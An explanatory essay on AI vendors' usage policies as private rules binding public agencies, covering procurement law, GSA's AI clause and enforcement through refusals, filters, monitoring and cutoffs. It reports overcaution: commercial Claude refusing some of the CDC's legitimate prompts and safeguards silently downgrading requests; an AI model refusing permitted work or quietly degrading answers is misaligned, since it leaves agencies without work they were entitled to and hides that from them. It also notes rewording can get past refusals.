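# AI Usage Policies as Private Rules for Public Agencies

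## What a usage policy is and why it is compared with law

A usage policy, or acceptable-use policy, is an AI company's set of rules for what customers may do with its models. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes its policy as "the rules for what you can and can't do with Claude." Software firms and web hosts have published similar rules for decades, and most customers never have reason to read them, because few businesses want to do what the rules forbid. But when a public agency buys a model, the developer's usage policy comes with it, and that policy may forbid something the law allows the agency to do. Legislatures authorize police forces to watch people, benefits offices to decide who gets money, and armies to use force.

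That overlap is why usage policies are compared with law. President Trump made the comparison in February 2026, when the Defense Department and Anthropic were in dispute over such restrictions. In a post quoted in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), he accused the company of trying to make the department "obey their Terms of Service instead of our Constitution." Whether the accusation has any merit depends largely on what the policies contain.

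### What the policies contain

The current version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) took effect on November 12, 2026. It applies to anyone who submits inputs to the company's products, including people who use Claude through a cloud provider, a reseller or another firm's software. Some of its rules prohibit certain uses for everyone. Others set conditions on uses that could harm a person's health, finances or legal rights, and others apply to particular products, such as chatbots that talk to the public. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, are shorter and cover much of the same ground. Most of the prohibitions in both policies, such as those on malware, fraud and the sexual exploitation of children, would pose no problem for a public body.

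A usage policy differs from the document Anthropic calls Claude's "constitution," which describes the values the company wants the model to have. The legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2026) points out in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* that the constitution played no part in Anthropic's quarrel with the Defense Department. That dispute was over contractual limits on the customer.

For a city police department, the important prohibition is on using Claude to "make or suggest decisions in law enforcement or criminal justice processes." Anthropic lists decisions ranging from opening an investigation to arrest, charge, sentencing and early release, and the same part of the policy prohibits facial recognition and predictive policing. Police may still use the model for legal research and analysis. Because the ban covers suggestions, it seems to apply to a detective who pastes in forty tips from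 the public and asks which ones deserve a visit, even if no statute forbids the request and the detective makes the final choice. Human review, which satisfies Anthropic in many other sensitive areas, does not make this use acceptable.

Other vendors restrict the police in other ways. OpenAI requires its review and approval before anyone uses its services for law enforcement, and it prohibits some techniques, including real-time remote biometric identification in public spaces (for example, picking people out of a crowd by their faces). Microsoft's *AI code of conduct* names a specific type of public agency, forbidding facial recognition "by or for a state or local police department in the United States." Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump's America*, which relies on reporting by the news site Semafor, says Anthropic's policy has already caused problems for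 federal agencies, namely the FBI, the Secret Service and Immigration and Customs Enforcement.

A vendor's rule can also be stricter than a statute on the same subject. OpenAI's *Complying with the EU AI Act's prohibited practices requirements* explains to customers that the European Union's AI Act lets police use real-time biometric identification in public where it is strictly necessary for a few purposes, such as finding an abducted person or preventing a terrorist attack. OpenAI's usage policies list the same technique among the things customers may "never" do, with no exception for abductions. The company reserves the power to exempt particular partners from certain restrictions. Without such an exemption, a European police force looking for a kidnapped child could be barred by OpenAI's policies from using a technique that the law allows.

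Usage policies mostly set conditions on a benefits office's use of AI rather than prohibit it. Anthropic classes any recommendation about a person's public benefits as high-risk, whether it concerns eligibility, the amount, or suspending or ending payments. Before the office acts on the recommendation, a qualified person with authority to change it must review it, and the office must tell the claimant that AI was involved. Where the law permits, Anthropic waives the review if the outcome is wholly favourable, such as the grant of a benefit, but a reduced award still needs review. The requirements do not apply where the model only applies a fixed formula and makes no judgment about the individual. OpenAI likewise forbids automating high-stakes actions in "essential government services" without human review, and Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* bars automated decisions that materially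 harm individual rights without human supervision, with social welfare among its examples.

These procedural rules determine who must review a file before payments stop and what the claimant must be told. In the United States, statutes, agency regulations and the courts' interpretation of due process usually settle such matters. Anthropic's waiver for favourable decisions also reflects a judgment that errors against claimants matter more than errors in their favour, since a person must review a decision against the claimant but a mistaken award may go through unreviewed at the treasury's expense. Many people would make the same choice, though legislatures often debate it. Anthropic tells users to follow local law where it conflicts with the high-risk requirements or adds to them, but a statute that merely allows an office to automate does not conflict with those requirements, so they still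 apply.

### Terms written for governments

Vendors know that rules for the general public are poorly suited to some government work, and the largest government customers can get different rules. Anthropic reserves the power to sign contracts with "certain governmental customers" that tailor its restrictions to the customer's public mission and legal authorities. The contract's restrictions and safeguards must be adequate, "in Anthropic's judgment," to mitigate the harms the policy addresses. This clause was already in Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024).

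Anthropic has tailored its usage policy extensively for government agencies. *Expanding access to Claude for government*, an announcement from the Claude 3 period, described exceptions that let selected agencies use Claude for legally authorized foreign intelligence analysis, while the restrictions on weapons, censorship, disinformation campaigns and malicious cyber operations stayed in place. By January 2026, according to the District Court, the policy for Defense Department work also permitted offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. It still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, the two limits in dispute that winter.

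Not every agency obtains such terms, however. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. It refused some of the agency's prompts until Anthropic and its partners arranged access suited to the agency's mission. A county benefits office has far less bargaining power than the CDC and will probably accept the published policy as written.

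OpenAI has gone further towards a standing procedure. Its *Principles for National Security Partnerships*, which also cover law enforcement, list what the company will not support: mass domestic surveillance, high-stakes decisions without appropriate human judgment, and uses that evade legal obligations or oversight. OpenAI plans to apply the principles case by case and expects its decisions to build up into "case law," as judges' decisions do in the common law. But courts publish their decisions, while OpenAI promises only to share its precedents "with the company." A police force seeking approval may therefore be unable to read how OpenAI decided earlier requests. Although the principles set up a private approval process for government uses of AI, OpenAI acknowledges in them that it "is not elected and is not a government oversight body," and argues that democratic institutions, not a small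 group of private actors, should decide how governments use AI.

### Contract, regulation and delegated power

Three legal terms help classify usage policies. A contract is an agreement that courts will enforce, and it binds the parties because they agreed to it. A regulation, in the strict sense, is a rule that a public body makes under authority from a statute, and it binds everyone within its scope whether or not they agreed. Delegated power is authority that one body, typically a legislature, has passed to another. Congress, for example, lets the Environmental Protection Agency set limits on air pollution. Scholars also use "regulation" more loosely for any organized attempt to steer conduct by rules, and in that sense a company can regulate without holding public power. Some of the disagreement about usage policies comes from switching between these two senses of "regulation".

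A usage policy is legally part of a contract. Customers may use Anthropic's services "only in compliance with our Terms, including our Acceptable Use Policy," and the District Court described the version for military work as "a purely contractual limit." But a usage policy also looks much like a regulation, because its rules cover whole classes of users and conduct, and customers on standard terms do not help draft them.

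The vendor can also change the rules. OpenAI lists fourteen revisions between February 2021 and October 2026, and Anthropic revises its policy every year. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) gave customers five weeks' notice, from October 8 to November 12, and presented most of the changes as clarifications that drew partly on customers' feedback. A US federal agency that wants to change a regulation must ordinarily publish a proposal, take public comments and respond to the significant ones, but a vendor has no such duty to the public.

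Some of the revisions affect public bodies. An earlier Anthropic policy barred all law enforcement uses except a short list permitted to American agencies, such as call centre support and document summaries. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* of 2025 dropped this approach because the exceptions had made it hard to tell which uses were allowed. It also limited the high-risk requirements to consumer-facing uses, whereas the 2026 text applies them to anyone who uses Claude for a high-risk recommendation. If its contract adopts the policy as updated, a benefits office whose staff used Claude only internally could have been exempt from the human review rule in October and subject to it by mid-November, without signing anything new.

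Usage policies also resemble law in that breaking them can lead to sanctions. Anthropic may warn a customer, slow or limit its access, suspend it or cut it off. In the first half of 2026, the company banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, roughly one for every nine or ten appeals, according to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). The count includes bans for breaches of Anthropic's other terms and does not separate out public bodies, so it is evidence that Anthropic enforces its terms on a large scale, but not that it has ever sanctioned a public agency.

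One objection to comparing usage policies with law is that the agency agreed to the policy. A vendor can withdraw its product, but it cannot fine a police department or put its chief on trial, and the department can stop using the product first. The District Court treated it as undisputed that the Defense Department was free to pick another AI vendor. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many to choose from, and Anthropic repeatedly offered to help with the move. The rules also apply only to the vendor's product, which is probably the best reason for resisting the comparison with law. A police force that may not rank its tips with Claude may rank them by hand or with other software, whereas a regulation on ranking tips would apply to those methods too.

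The value of being free to leave a vendor varies. A benefits office that gave up Claude to escape the human review requirement would find similar requirements at OpenAI and Google, and a rule shared by the leading sellers is harder to avoid than one set by a single seller. Switching can also be slow. Abiri recounts that American forces kept using Claude in the strikes on Iran in March 2026, after the president had ordered every agency to stop, because the model was too deeply embedded in classified systems to remove. If the Pentagon could not leave immediately when it badly wanted to, a small agency with one technician may also find withdrawing its consent harder than giving it.

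A usage policy is a vendor's rule that binds an agency, along with the employees and contractors who work with the model. The vendor relies on a seller's ordinary right to set terms for its product. The agency accepts those terms under its power to make purchases, which legislatures seldom granted with terms like these in mind. The policy also affects people who never agreed to it. A claimant may get a second review of a benefits decision because of a contract that the claimant has never seen and ordinarily could not enforce. A burglary victim may wait longer for an arrest because of a similar contract, and voters who elected a mayor to modernize the police may learn that a company has a say in how that is done. The agency's consent explains why the agency is bound, but not why these other people should live with the result or whether the agency was entitled to consent on their behalf.

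American law has no doctrine made for this situation, but it offers three close comparisons. The private nondelegation doctrine is the constitutional rule that limits how far the government may give its power to private parties. The state action doctrine applies the Constitution's limits on government to a private party only when that party's conduct counts as the government's own. The third comparison is the record of privately written standards, such as building and electrical codes, that lawmakers have made binding by citing them in statutes and regulations.

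## How a company's policy comes to bind an agency

### Buying on the seller's terms

A federal agency that buys an AI model usually starts from the seller's terms. In 1994 Congress told agencies to prefer commercial products over products made to government specifications, and Part 12 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the main rulebook for federal purchasing, implements that preference. Under the long-standing text of Part 12, agencies must buy commercial software under "licenses customarily provided to the public," so long as the license is consistent with federal law and meets the government's needs. A company that sells to millions of customers on the same terms may charge more, or decline to sell, if one customer insists on different terms.

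Suppose the Department of Labor orders Claude accounts for its staff. A contracting officer, the official with authority to commit the government, signs the order. The order, or a larger contract behind it, includes the vendor's commercial terms, which require the customer to follow a usage policy on the vendor's website. The department's lawyers may negotiate over the terms without opening the policy, but it may still bind the department. In *CiyaSoft* (2018), a dispute over translation software, the Armed Services Board of Contract Appeals held that licence terms can bind the government even if it neither negotiated them nor saw them before delivery, as long as they are the seller's customary terms and do not violate federal law.

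Federal purchasing rules void some of the licence terms sellers write. The standard clause for commercial contracts, FAR 52.212-4, voids any term that would require the government to cover the seller's losses if doing so would violate the Anti-Deficiency Act, which forbids officials to commit money Congress has not provided. The term stays void even if an employee clicks "I agree". The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs large contracts that other agencies order from, adopted a stricter version of the clause in 2018. Under that version, federal law governs the licence, and a seller who believes the government has broken the terms must bring a claim and keep performing in the meantime.

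These filters catch few of the restrictions in a usage policy. A rule that Claude may not suggest whom to arrest commits no public money, and it is consistent with a statute that permits but does not require police to use such suggestions. The condition that the licence meet the agency's needs protects the agency better, but only if somebody reads the policy before signing. A contracting officer who knows that investigators want to rank tips can then refuse the term or buy something else.

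GSA's version of the clause matters more when a vendor revises its policy. The seller may update its terms after the award if the change is not material, but a change to the government's rights or obligations is material and needs both parties' signatures. Anthropic's revision of November 2026, which extended human review to benefits recommendations used only inside an office, would probably count as material. A federal agency that bought on GSA's terms could therefore keep using the old policy until it signed the new one. A county that bought on Anthropic's own terms might not have that protection.

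FAR 52.212-4 also ranks the parts of a contract in case they contradict each other. The schedule of supplies and services, which describes what the government is buying, comes first. The paragraphs on matters such as disputes, payment and unauthorized obligations come second, and the clauses that carry out statutes and executive orders come third. Software licences and other addenda rank fourth. If the schedule promises a model "for use in criminal investigations," it should override a usage policy that forbids such use. If the schedule lists only 500 Claude accounts, it doesn't contradict the usage policy, so the policy governs.

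The FAR text is changing. Since November 3, 2025, GSA has used a rewritten Part 12, which it adopted as a "class deviation," an authorized departure from the published regulation for a whole category of purchases.

### Four routes to the same model

An agency can buy directly from the vendor. GSA's OneGov programme negotiates prices with technology companies for the whole government, and *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026) reported a 40% discount on metered use of Claude with no minimum purchase. In a direct contract, the vendor promises the service, the agency promises to pay and to follow the terms, and each can enforce the other's promise. Under the Contract Disputes Act of 1978, the vendor takes a claim to the contracting officer and can then go to a board of contract appeals or the Court of Federal Claims. Its usual remedy is money,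 though it would be hard to put a dollar figure on Anthropic's loss when an investigator ranks tips with Claude. The agency can end the contract because the vendor breached it or because the agency no longer wants the product.

Some agencies can instead use an "other transaction," an agreement that Congress lets them make outside the ordinary procurement rules. The Defense Department uses these agreements for research and prototypes, and its 2025 deal with OpenAI, worth up to $200 million, was one. The agency and vendor still contract with each other, as in a direct purchase, but the FAR's list of void terms and its order of precedence do not apply unless the negotiators include them. A usage policy binds the agency only if the agreement adopts it, and the agency can negotiate every term. The Contract Disputes Act generally does not cover these agreements either, so they tend to include their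 own dispute procedures. A vendor suing for breach would probably have to rely on the Court of Federal Claims' general jurisdiction over contracts with the United States.

The promises are more complicated when a prime contractor builds the model into its own product, as Palantir has done with Claude. The vendor promises the prime contractor access to the model, and the prime contractor promises to obey the usage policy and often to make its users obey it. Under a separate contract, the prime contractor promises the agency a working product. The agency has promised the vendor nothing, and it may not know which of the vendor's rules apply. If agency staff break the usage policy, the vendor's contractual claim is against the prime contractor, as is the agency's claim if the vendor withdraws the model. A prime contractor can sometimes bring a vendor's claim against the government in its own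 name, but it may be reluctant to sue its customer on a supplier's behalf.

A cloud marketplace adds at least one more company. An agency may pay a reseller for credit with a cloud provider, use the credit to run a model, and accept the model vendor's terms as a condition of access. The reseller holds the government contract and the cloud provider supplies the computing. The vendor has no purchase order from the agency, only a licence that the agency accepted. It is unsettled whether such a vendor can sue the agency. Avue, a software company, sold subscriptions to a federal agency through a reseller, Carahsoft, and later claimed that the agency had broken its licence. In 2024 the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit held that a board of contract appeals could hear the case, because Avue's allegation that it had a contract with the government was plausible enough. The court left the board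 to decide whether the licence was such a contract.

Copyright law can also give a company a claim against an agency it has no contract with. The German firm Bitmanagement had no contract with the Navy, which had bought its 3D graphics software through a reseller and copied it onto hundreds of thousands of computers. In 2021 the Federal Circuit still held the Navy liable for infringement, because it had ignored a condition on how it would track the software's users. That precedent is less useful to an AI vendor, because an agency that sends prompts to a model on someone else's servers doesn't copy the model. A breach of the usage policy would therefore rarely infringe the vendor's copyright.

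### Why no rulemaking takes place

The Administrative Procedure Act requires federal agencies to take public comments on proposed rules, but this requirement does not apply when an agency accepts a vendor's usage policy. The Act exempts any matter relating to "public property, loans, grants, benefits, or contracts" (5 U.S.C. § 553(a)(2)). Even if a department announced that all its offices would follow OpenAI's usage policies whenever they bought OpenAI's models, the Act would not require it to ask the public first.

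A later statute, 41 U.S.C. 1707, restores part of the duty by ordinarily requiring an agency to publish a procurement policy or regulation for comment if it will significantly affect people outside the agency or impose significant costs on contractors. But the statute covers the government's own purchasing rules, not a term in one seller's licence. So a federal agency normally has to consult the public before it adopts a general clause overriding vendors' policies, but not before it accepts those policies.

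The exemption from public comment covers benefits as well as contracts, so a federal department can change many benefit procedures without taking comments unless another statute requires it. The Department of Health and Human Services promised in 1971 to take comments on such matters anyway, but withdrew the promise in 2025. A human review requirement could therefore take effect without public comment whether a vendor or the department wrote it, though only the department would answer to Congress for its choice.

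Even the government's general purchasing rules now often take effect before formal rulemaking. In *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275*, a memo to GSA's contracting staff, Koses (2026) acknowledged that these regulations have a significant effect beyond GSA, but said that changes would be issued first as deviations, with a full notice and comment period to follow. GSA used this procedure for its AI clause.

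### GSA's clause and the refusal ban

GSA published the first draft of the clause, numbered 552.239-7001, on March 6, 2026, shortly after the government's break with Anthropic. The draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have given the government an irrevocable licence, for the length of the contract, to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose." It also provided that the system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of a company's discretionary policies. The Defense Department had already called for "any lawful use" language in its own contracts in a January 2026 memo. GSA's draft would have extended similar terms to civilian agencies.

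To make the clause effective, the drafters treated it as part of the schedule of supplies and services, which put it at the top of the order of precedence, well above the vendor's licence. The clause also prevailed over the policies of any "service provider," a company that supplied the AI without being a party to the government's contract. *GSA's New AI Clause*, by the law firm Baker Botts, summed up the effect in the heading "Vendor safety policies are overridden."

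The ban on refusals had limits. GSA did not require companies to retrain a model or alter its weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Since developers train models to decline some requests, a refusal might have broken the ban even though the only fix was a change GSA had said it would not demand. The draft also let an agency and a contractor agree to revise the licence, which included the ban, when placing an order. An agency content with Anthropic's limits could have agreed to keep them.

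Prime contractors were in a harder position because the draft made them responsible for the service provider's compliance. As Baker Botts pointed out, a contractor's only agreement with its provider may be a click-through one that it cannot negotiate. The contractor would then have promised the government every lawful use of the model while promising the provider to prevent some of those uses. If an agency ran an analysis that was lawful but prohibited by the provider, the contractor would have had to break one of those promises.

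GSA's main catalogue of contracts, the Multiple Award Schedule, typically includes vendors' standard licences, but the draft clause did not mention them, as the law firm Wiley noted in *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* (2026). GSA had released the clause as part of a routine update to the Schedule and allowed two weeks for comments, a process that Sheppard Mullin's *GSA's New Proposed "American AI" Clause for Schedule Contracts* (2026) contrasted with traditional notice-and-comment rulemaking. After industry requests, GSA extended the deadline to April 3 and left the clause out of that update.

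### The June draft and the objections to it

GSA published the second draft in the Federal Register on June 17 as *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), with comments due by August 3. The draft narrowed the subject from AI systems in general to the protection of government data in large language models, and it dropped the provisions that most threatened usage policies. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) described a retreat from the "any lawful Government purpose" licence and new protections, such as written notice and a chance to fix a breach before GSA could terminate for cause. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (2026) reported that GSA had also removed the ban on policy-based refusals and limited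 the remaining licence to the contract's scope.

With those provisions gone, the argument moved to other subjects, including "flowdown" obligations, the duties that a prime contractor must pass on to its suppliers. In PSC (2026), the Professional Services Council, a trade association of government contractors, welcomed the narrower licence but called some of these obligations unworkable. The June draft extended them through the whole supply chain. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) warned in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* that this included developers who might not be party to the prime contract. A developer that publishes its model's weights for anyone to download may not know that a contractor is running the model for the government. Nvidia's chief external affairs officer, Bruce Andrews, argued that obligations "should follow the data, not the model's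 authorship."

The software industry group BSA wanted a broader exception for commercial products. It believed the clause should cover companies that provide language model services only if they design, build, deploy and operate custom systems for the government. Palantir asked GSA to withdraw the rule altogether. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) also reported that large technology companies objected to the possible exclusion of open-source AI and to the "unbiased AI principles," requirements for truthfulness and political neutrality that came from an executive order. An essay in Lawfare criticized the draft for not defining "government usage context," a phrase that helped determine which information about the government's work the clause protected.

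GSA accepted several of these points. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reported that the final version requires flowdown only to subcontractors that handle government data, exempts fully open models from the flowdown of foreign-control rules, and defines government usage context. GSA also removed most of the language on unbiased AI, including the ban on embedding "partisan or ideological judgments," and capped a contractor's liability for decommissioning costs at 25% of the affected order. But it kept the clause, which Palantir had wanted withdrawn, and did not extend the exemption for fully open models to open-weight ones.

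### What the final clause does

GSA issued the clause at the end of September 2026 as a class deviation, effective October 19. Contracting officers could use it immediately in new contracts and could choose to add it to existing ones. The clause applies when the government buys a language model, or a product that has one as a material feature, and government data goes into or comes out of the model. It does not cover a contractor's purely internal use of AI.

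According to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, the clause, when it applies, takes precedence over any conflicting company policy, terms of service or click-through agreement. This resembles the March draft, but precedence matters only where two terms conflict, and the clause is now mostly about data, documentation and testing. If a vendor's terms let it train new models on an agency's prompts, the clause's protection of government data would override them. But nothing in the clause obviously conflicts with a usage policy that forbids police from using AI to rank tips, so that ban would probably still apply, and an agency that wanted to use AI this way would have to negotiate for it.

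The data rules may indirectly weaken usage policies. A vendor enforces its policy partly by monitoring how customers use the model, but the clause gives hosting, support, security and similar providers access to government data "only to the extent necessary" to perform the contract. Anthropic might argue that checking for prohibited uses is part of performing the contract. An agency could reply that the model works just as well without the checks.

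Neither Wiley's account nor Will's reports that the March ban on refusals returned. The contractor must instead use "reasonable efforts" to train and configure the model to "respond to user prompts seeking factual information or analysis," and to prioritize accuracy and objectivity. An agency might cite this wording if a model declined to analyse a lawful but sensitive file. But a promise of reasonable efforts is much weaker than a flat ban, and the passage seems aimed at the quality of answers. The government may also run its own tests on the model and suspend its use at any time, so an agency that dislikes a model's refusals can document them and stop using it.

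Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, thought the softer wording gave officials less room to "force the hand of a vendor," but still left some. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation had a related worry about the government's right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content." She thought the government could stretch that phrase to exclude companies whose models it disliked (Will, 2026, *'Hallelujah': Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*).

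The clause's notice rules cover changes to the model better than changes to the usage policy. A contractor has seven calendar days to report a material change that increases bias, reduces safety guardrails or behavioural constraints, or makes the model less capable or truthful. The period runs from the day the contractor identifies the change, so the notice is not advance warning, as Zava (2026) observes in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*. Because the rule covers weaker guardrails and not stricter ones, a vendor that tightened its usage policy would not have to report it under this provision unless the change also degraded the model's performance. An agency whose model began declining requests it used to answer could call that degradation, but a new prohibition that changed only the written policy would not count.

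Before a contractor replaces a model, it must use reasonable efforts to give the agency access to the old and new versions side by side, for 30 days if the change is major and 15 if it is minor. The agency can use that time to check whether the new version refuses more of its work. If another company controls the retirement date, the contractor need only notify the agency within five business days of learning about the retirement and make best efforts to provide the successor when it becomes available. An agency that bought the model inside a prime contractor's product may therefore have much less time to test the replacement.

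### How a state or city buys

When states and cities spend their own money, they follow state procurement codes and local ordinances rather than the FAR. A large state buying an expensive system often insists on its own standard technology terms. Some states void particular clauses by statute, much as the federal rules do. Colorado, for example, does not let a contractor's terms require the state to indemnify anyone. States also pool their bargaining power through cooperative contracts, which let a small city buy on terms a larger buyer negotiated.

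If a police department's subscription to an AI model costs less than the threshold for competitive bidding, an employee may be able to buy it with a government card and click through the vendor's standard terms. The city might later argue that the employee had no authority to accept them, since people who deal with a city generally have to find out what its officers may sign. But the vendor can still close the account, so the argument would not help a detective who needs the model today. Any lawsuit would normally be heard in state court, under state contract law and subject to any immunity from suit the state has kept.

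Federal terms sometimes reach local government. Congress allows states and cities to buy information technology through GSA's Schedule, and GSA's March draft defined "Government" to include every body entitled to buy through it. Under that definition, a county sheriff ordering from the Schedule could have received the same "any lawful Government purpose" licence as the FBI, but would have been subject to the published usage policy if he or she had bought the same model with a card on the vendor's website.

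## How the limits are enforced against public bodies

A sheriff who buys access to an AI model with a card accepts the vendor's usage policy, but a deputy can still type a request that the policy forbids. The vendor can enforce the policy by training the model to refuse such requests, filtering requests, monitoring customers, warning or suspending them, ending the service, or suing. Each method depends on what the vendor can see and control, which is very little on some government systems.

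### Refusals and filters

Developers teach a model to refuse by rewarding it, during training, for declining certain kinds of request. The vendor only needs to control the training. It doesn't have to monitor the customer, and the model still refuses when it runs on servers the vendor cannot reach. The refusal comes within seconds of the request. The employee who typed the request can reword it, which sometimes works, but has nobody to appeal to on the spot. A lasting fix usually requires the vendor's help or a different model.

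Refusals are an imprecise way to apply a usage policy, because the model often has little information beyond the words of a request about who is asking or under what authority. A public health laboratory's question about a pathogen can look like a terrorist's. If a detective pastes in forty tips, they may look like any other list to sort, so Claude might rank them even though Anthropic forbids that use.

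Filters are separate programs that check prompts and answers as they pass between the user and the model. The vendor, or a cloud provider acting for it, has to run the filter and let it read the traffic. A filter works as fast as a trained refusal and is much easier to change, since the vendor can loosen it for one customer without retraining anything. An agency that complains therefore has a fair chance of a quick fix, if it knows a filter caused the problem. An analyst who isn't told that an answer has been downgraded has no reason to complain. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic faced a backlash in June 2026 because safeguards on its Claude Fable 5 model had silently downgraded some requests, and that the company changed course.

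### The CDC and the Pentagon

The August 2026 order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes two agencies at opposite ends of this range. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some of the CDC's prompts. That version has trained behaviour, real-time safeguards that sometimes intervene, and the usage policy behind them. The order does not identify which of these caused the refusals, but it attributes them to the CDC's use of the commercial version instead of Claude Gov, the version for national security customers.

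Anthropic began working with its partners on a fix once it learned of the problem. An email from the company's later contract talks with the Defense Department described the issue as "now almost resolved," so it had evidently not been fully fixed by then. Government lawyers later cited the episode as a reason to distrust Anthropic. The court found nothing in the record to suggest that the CDC considered the limits malicious or even negligent, or that it was unhappy with the solution.

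On military systems, Anthropic had almost none of these tools. A safeguard on Claude Gov gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the safeguard cannot block anything. Nor can the company read the department's prompts, alter a model after deployment or shut it down. To change the model's behaviour it would have to train a replacement, which the department and its cloud providers would test before approving. The ban on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare was therefore only a promise, which the companies running the platforms had made to Anthropic. (The Pentagon later said that Anthropic had also sought an approval role in operations, though the court found no evidence of any restriction beyond the usage policies.)

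Training could still have had some effect, since Claude Gov keeps some of the commercial model's protections. But the department tests each version on the kinds of tasks it plans to give it, so it would probably discover an inconvenient refusal before relying on the model and could then reject that version.

The commercial safeguards stopped the CDC from doing work that Anthropic was willing to allow once it heard about the problem. The Defense Department could have broken the two rules Anthropic cared about most, and the company might have learned of it only from a contractor or a newspaper. In these two cases, how strictly a limit applied depended on whose servers ran the model and which version the agency had bought, and had little to do with how much Anthropic valued the limit.

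### Monitoring, suspension and court

Monitoring lets a vendor find breaches that refusals and filters miss, but the vendor needs access to prompts, or at least to records of how the customer uses the model. When a customer buys through another company's cloud, the vendor may have neither. Under Anthropic's (2024) terms for customers who used Claude through Google's cloud, the company received figures on the volume of use but not the content. For federal buyers, GSA's AI clause also limits providers' access to government data.

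A vendor that cannot monitor how an agency uses its product can still ask the agency. The terms for Anthropic's products on GSA's Schedule, which the reseller Carahsoft supplies, require the customer to cooperate with "reasonable requests for information," including requests to verify how it uses the service. Such requests are slow and rely on the customer's honesty. A police department could dispute whether a request was reasonable, and an intelligence agency would probably say that the information was classified.

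If the vendor finds a breach, it can warn the customer or suspend the account. A vendor that knows which account is responsible and controls access to the service can act within minutes. The chance to object usually comes afterwards. Under Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals*, people who think a ban was wrong must log in with the banned account and fill out a form, and Anthropic promises to reply "as soon as we can." The page sets no deadline and mentions no outside reviewer. An agency that uses Claude inside a prime contractor's product may have no account of its own, and would then have to rely on the contractor to object.

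Termination requires the same control as suspension and can be just as quick, but the contract may restrict it. GSA's terms require a seller to keep performing during a dispute, so a vendor that cut off a federal agency could itself be in breach. A city that accepted the vendor's own terms would have a weaker case. A vendor that cannot access its model, as on the Pentagon's systems, can still decline to supply the next one. This would take months to harm the agency, but it eventually would because models improve so fast.

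The threat that a supplier will withdraw may be enough to influence an agency. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) argues that this possibility changes the bargaining between an armed force and its supplier, particularly once the force has built its procedures around one family of models. The paper is conceptual and doesn't measure the effect. A large customer also has leverage, as the Pentagon's threats against Anthropic show.

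A lawsuit gives the agency the best chance to defend itself, with a judge, rules of evidence and an appeal. It is also the slowest method and the hardest for the vendor to use. The vendor must prove what the agency did with the model, which is difficult if it cannot see the prompts. A vendor that wins against a federal agency usually gets money rather than an order to stop, and the amount can be small. Bitmanagement sued the Navy in 2016 and was awarded about $154,000 in 2022, after asking for more than $150 million. No AI vendor appears to have sued a public agency for breaking a usage policy.

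### Microsoft and the Israeli intelligence unit

The clearest example of a vendor withdrawing services from a public body is from outside the United States. In August 2025 the Guardian and two Israeli publications reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. The archive held as much as 8,000 terabytes in a Dutch data centre, according to the Irish Examiner's *Microsoft blocks Israel's use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*, a reprint of the Guardian's follow-up story. Seven weeks after the first report, Microsoft disabled some of the unit's storage and AI services.

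Microsoft applied its own terms of service, which prohibit using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians, and made the decision itself. It hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* says that the company gave Israel's defence ministry an opportunity to show that its use complied with the terms, so the ministry had a form of hearing, but only before its supplier.

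Microsoft's privacy commitments barred the investigators from opening the ministry's files, so they worked from the company's own business records, such as financial statements and emails. They found evidence about the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and AI services that supported parts of the Guardian's account. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, thanked the newspaper for its reporting and wrote in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that its sources had information the company "could not access."

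Without those sources, Microsoft might not have acted. In May, after Microsoft had interviewed dozens of employees and hired an outside firm, its *Statement on the issues relating to technology services in Israel and Gaza* (2025) reported no evidence to date that anyone had used its Azure and AI technologies to target or harm people in the Gaza conflict. Whether the unit was storing intercepted calls was a separate question, so the two findings don't strictly conflict, but the first review did not lead Microsoft to cut off any services. IHRB's *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* attributes the later decision to outside journalism and the legal review that followed, not to complaints from staff. The Guardian's story also mentions pressure from employees and investors. The journalists supplied evidence that Microsoft lacked, and the pressure probably made that evidence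 harder to ignore.

Unit 8200 seems to have lost little from the cutoff. It moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the first report, well before Microsoft acted, and intelligence sources said it planned to transfer the archive to Amazon Web Services. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to the Guardian's request for comment, so the new supplier remains unconfirmed. *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role* (Berger, 2025) reports that Israeli military officials told local media they had backed up the data and that the cutoff did not damage operations. Officials would probably play down any damage, but the early transfer supports their account. Microsoft also continued to sell the ministry other services, including cybersecurity and translation.

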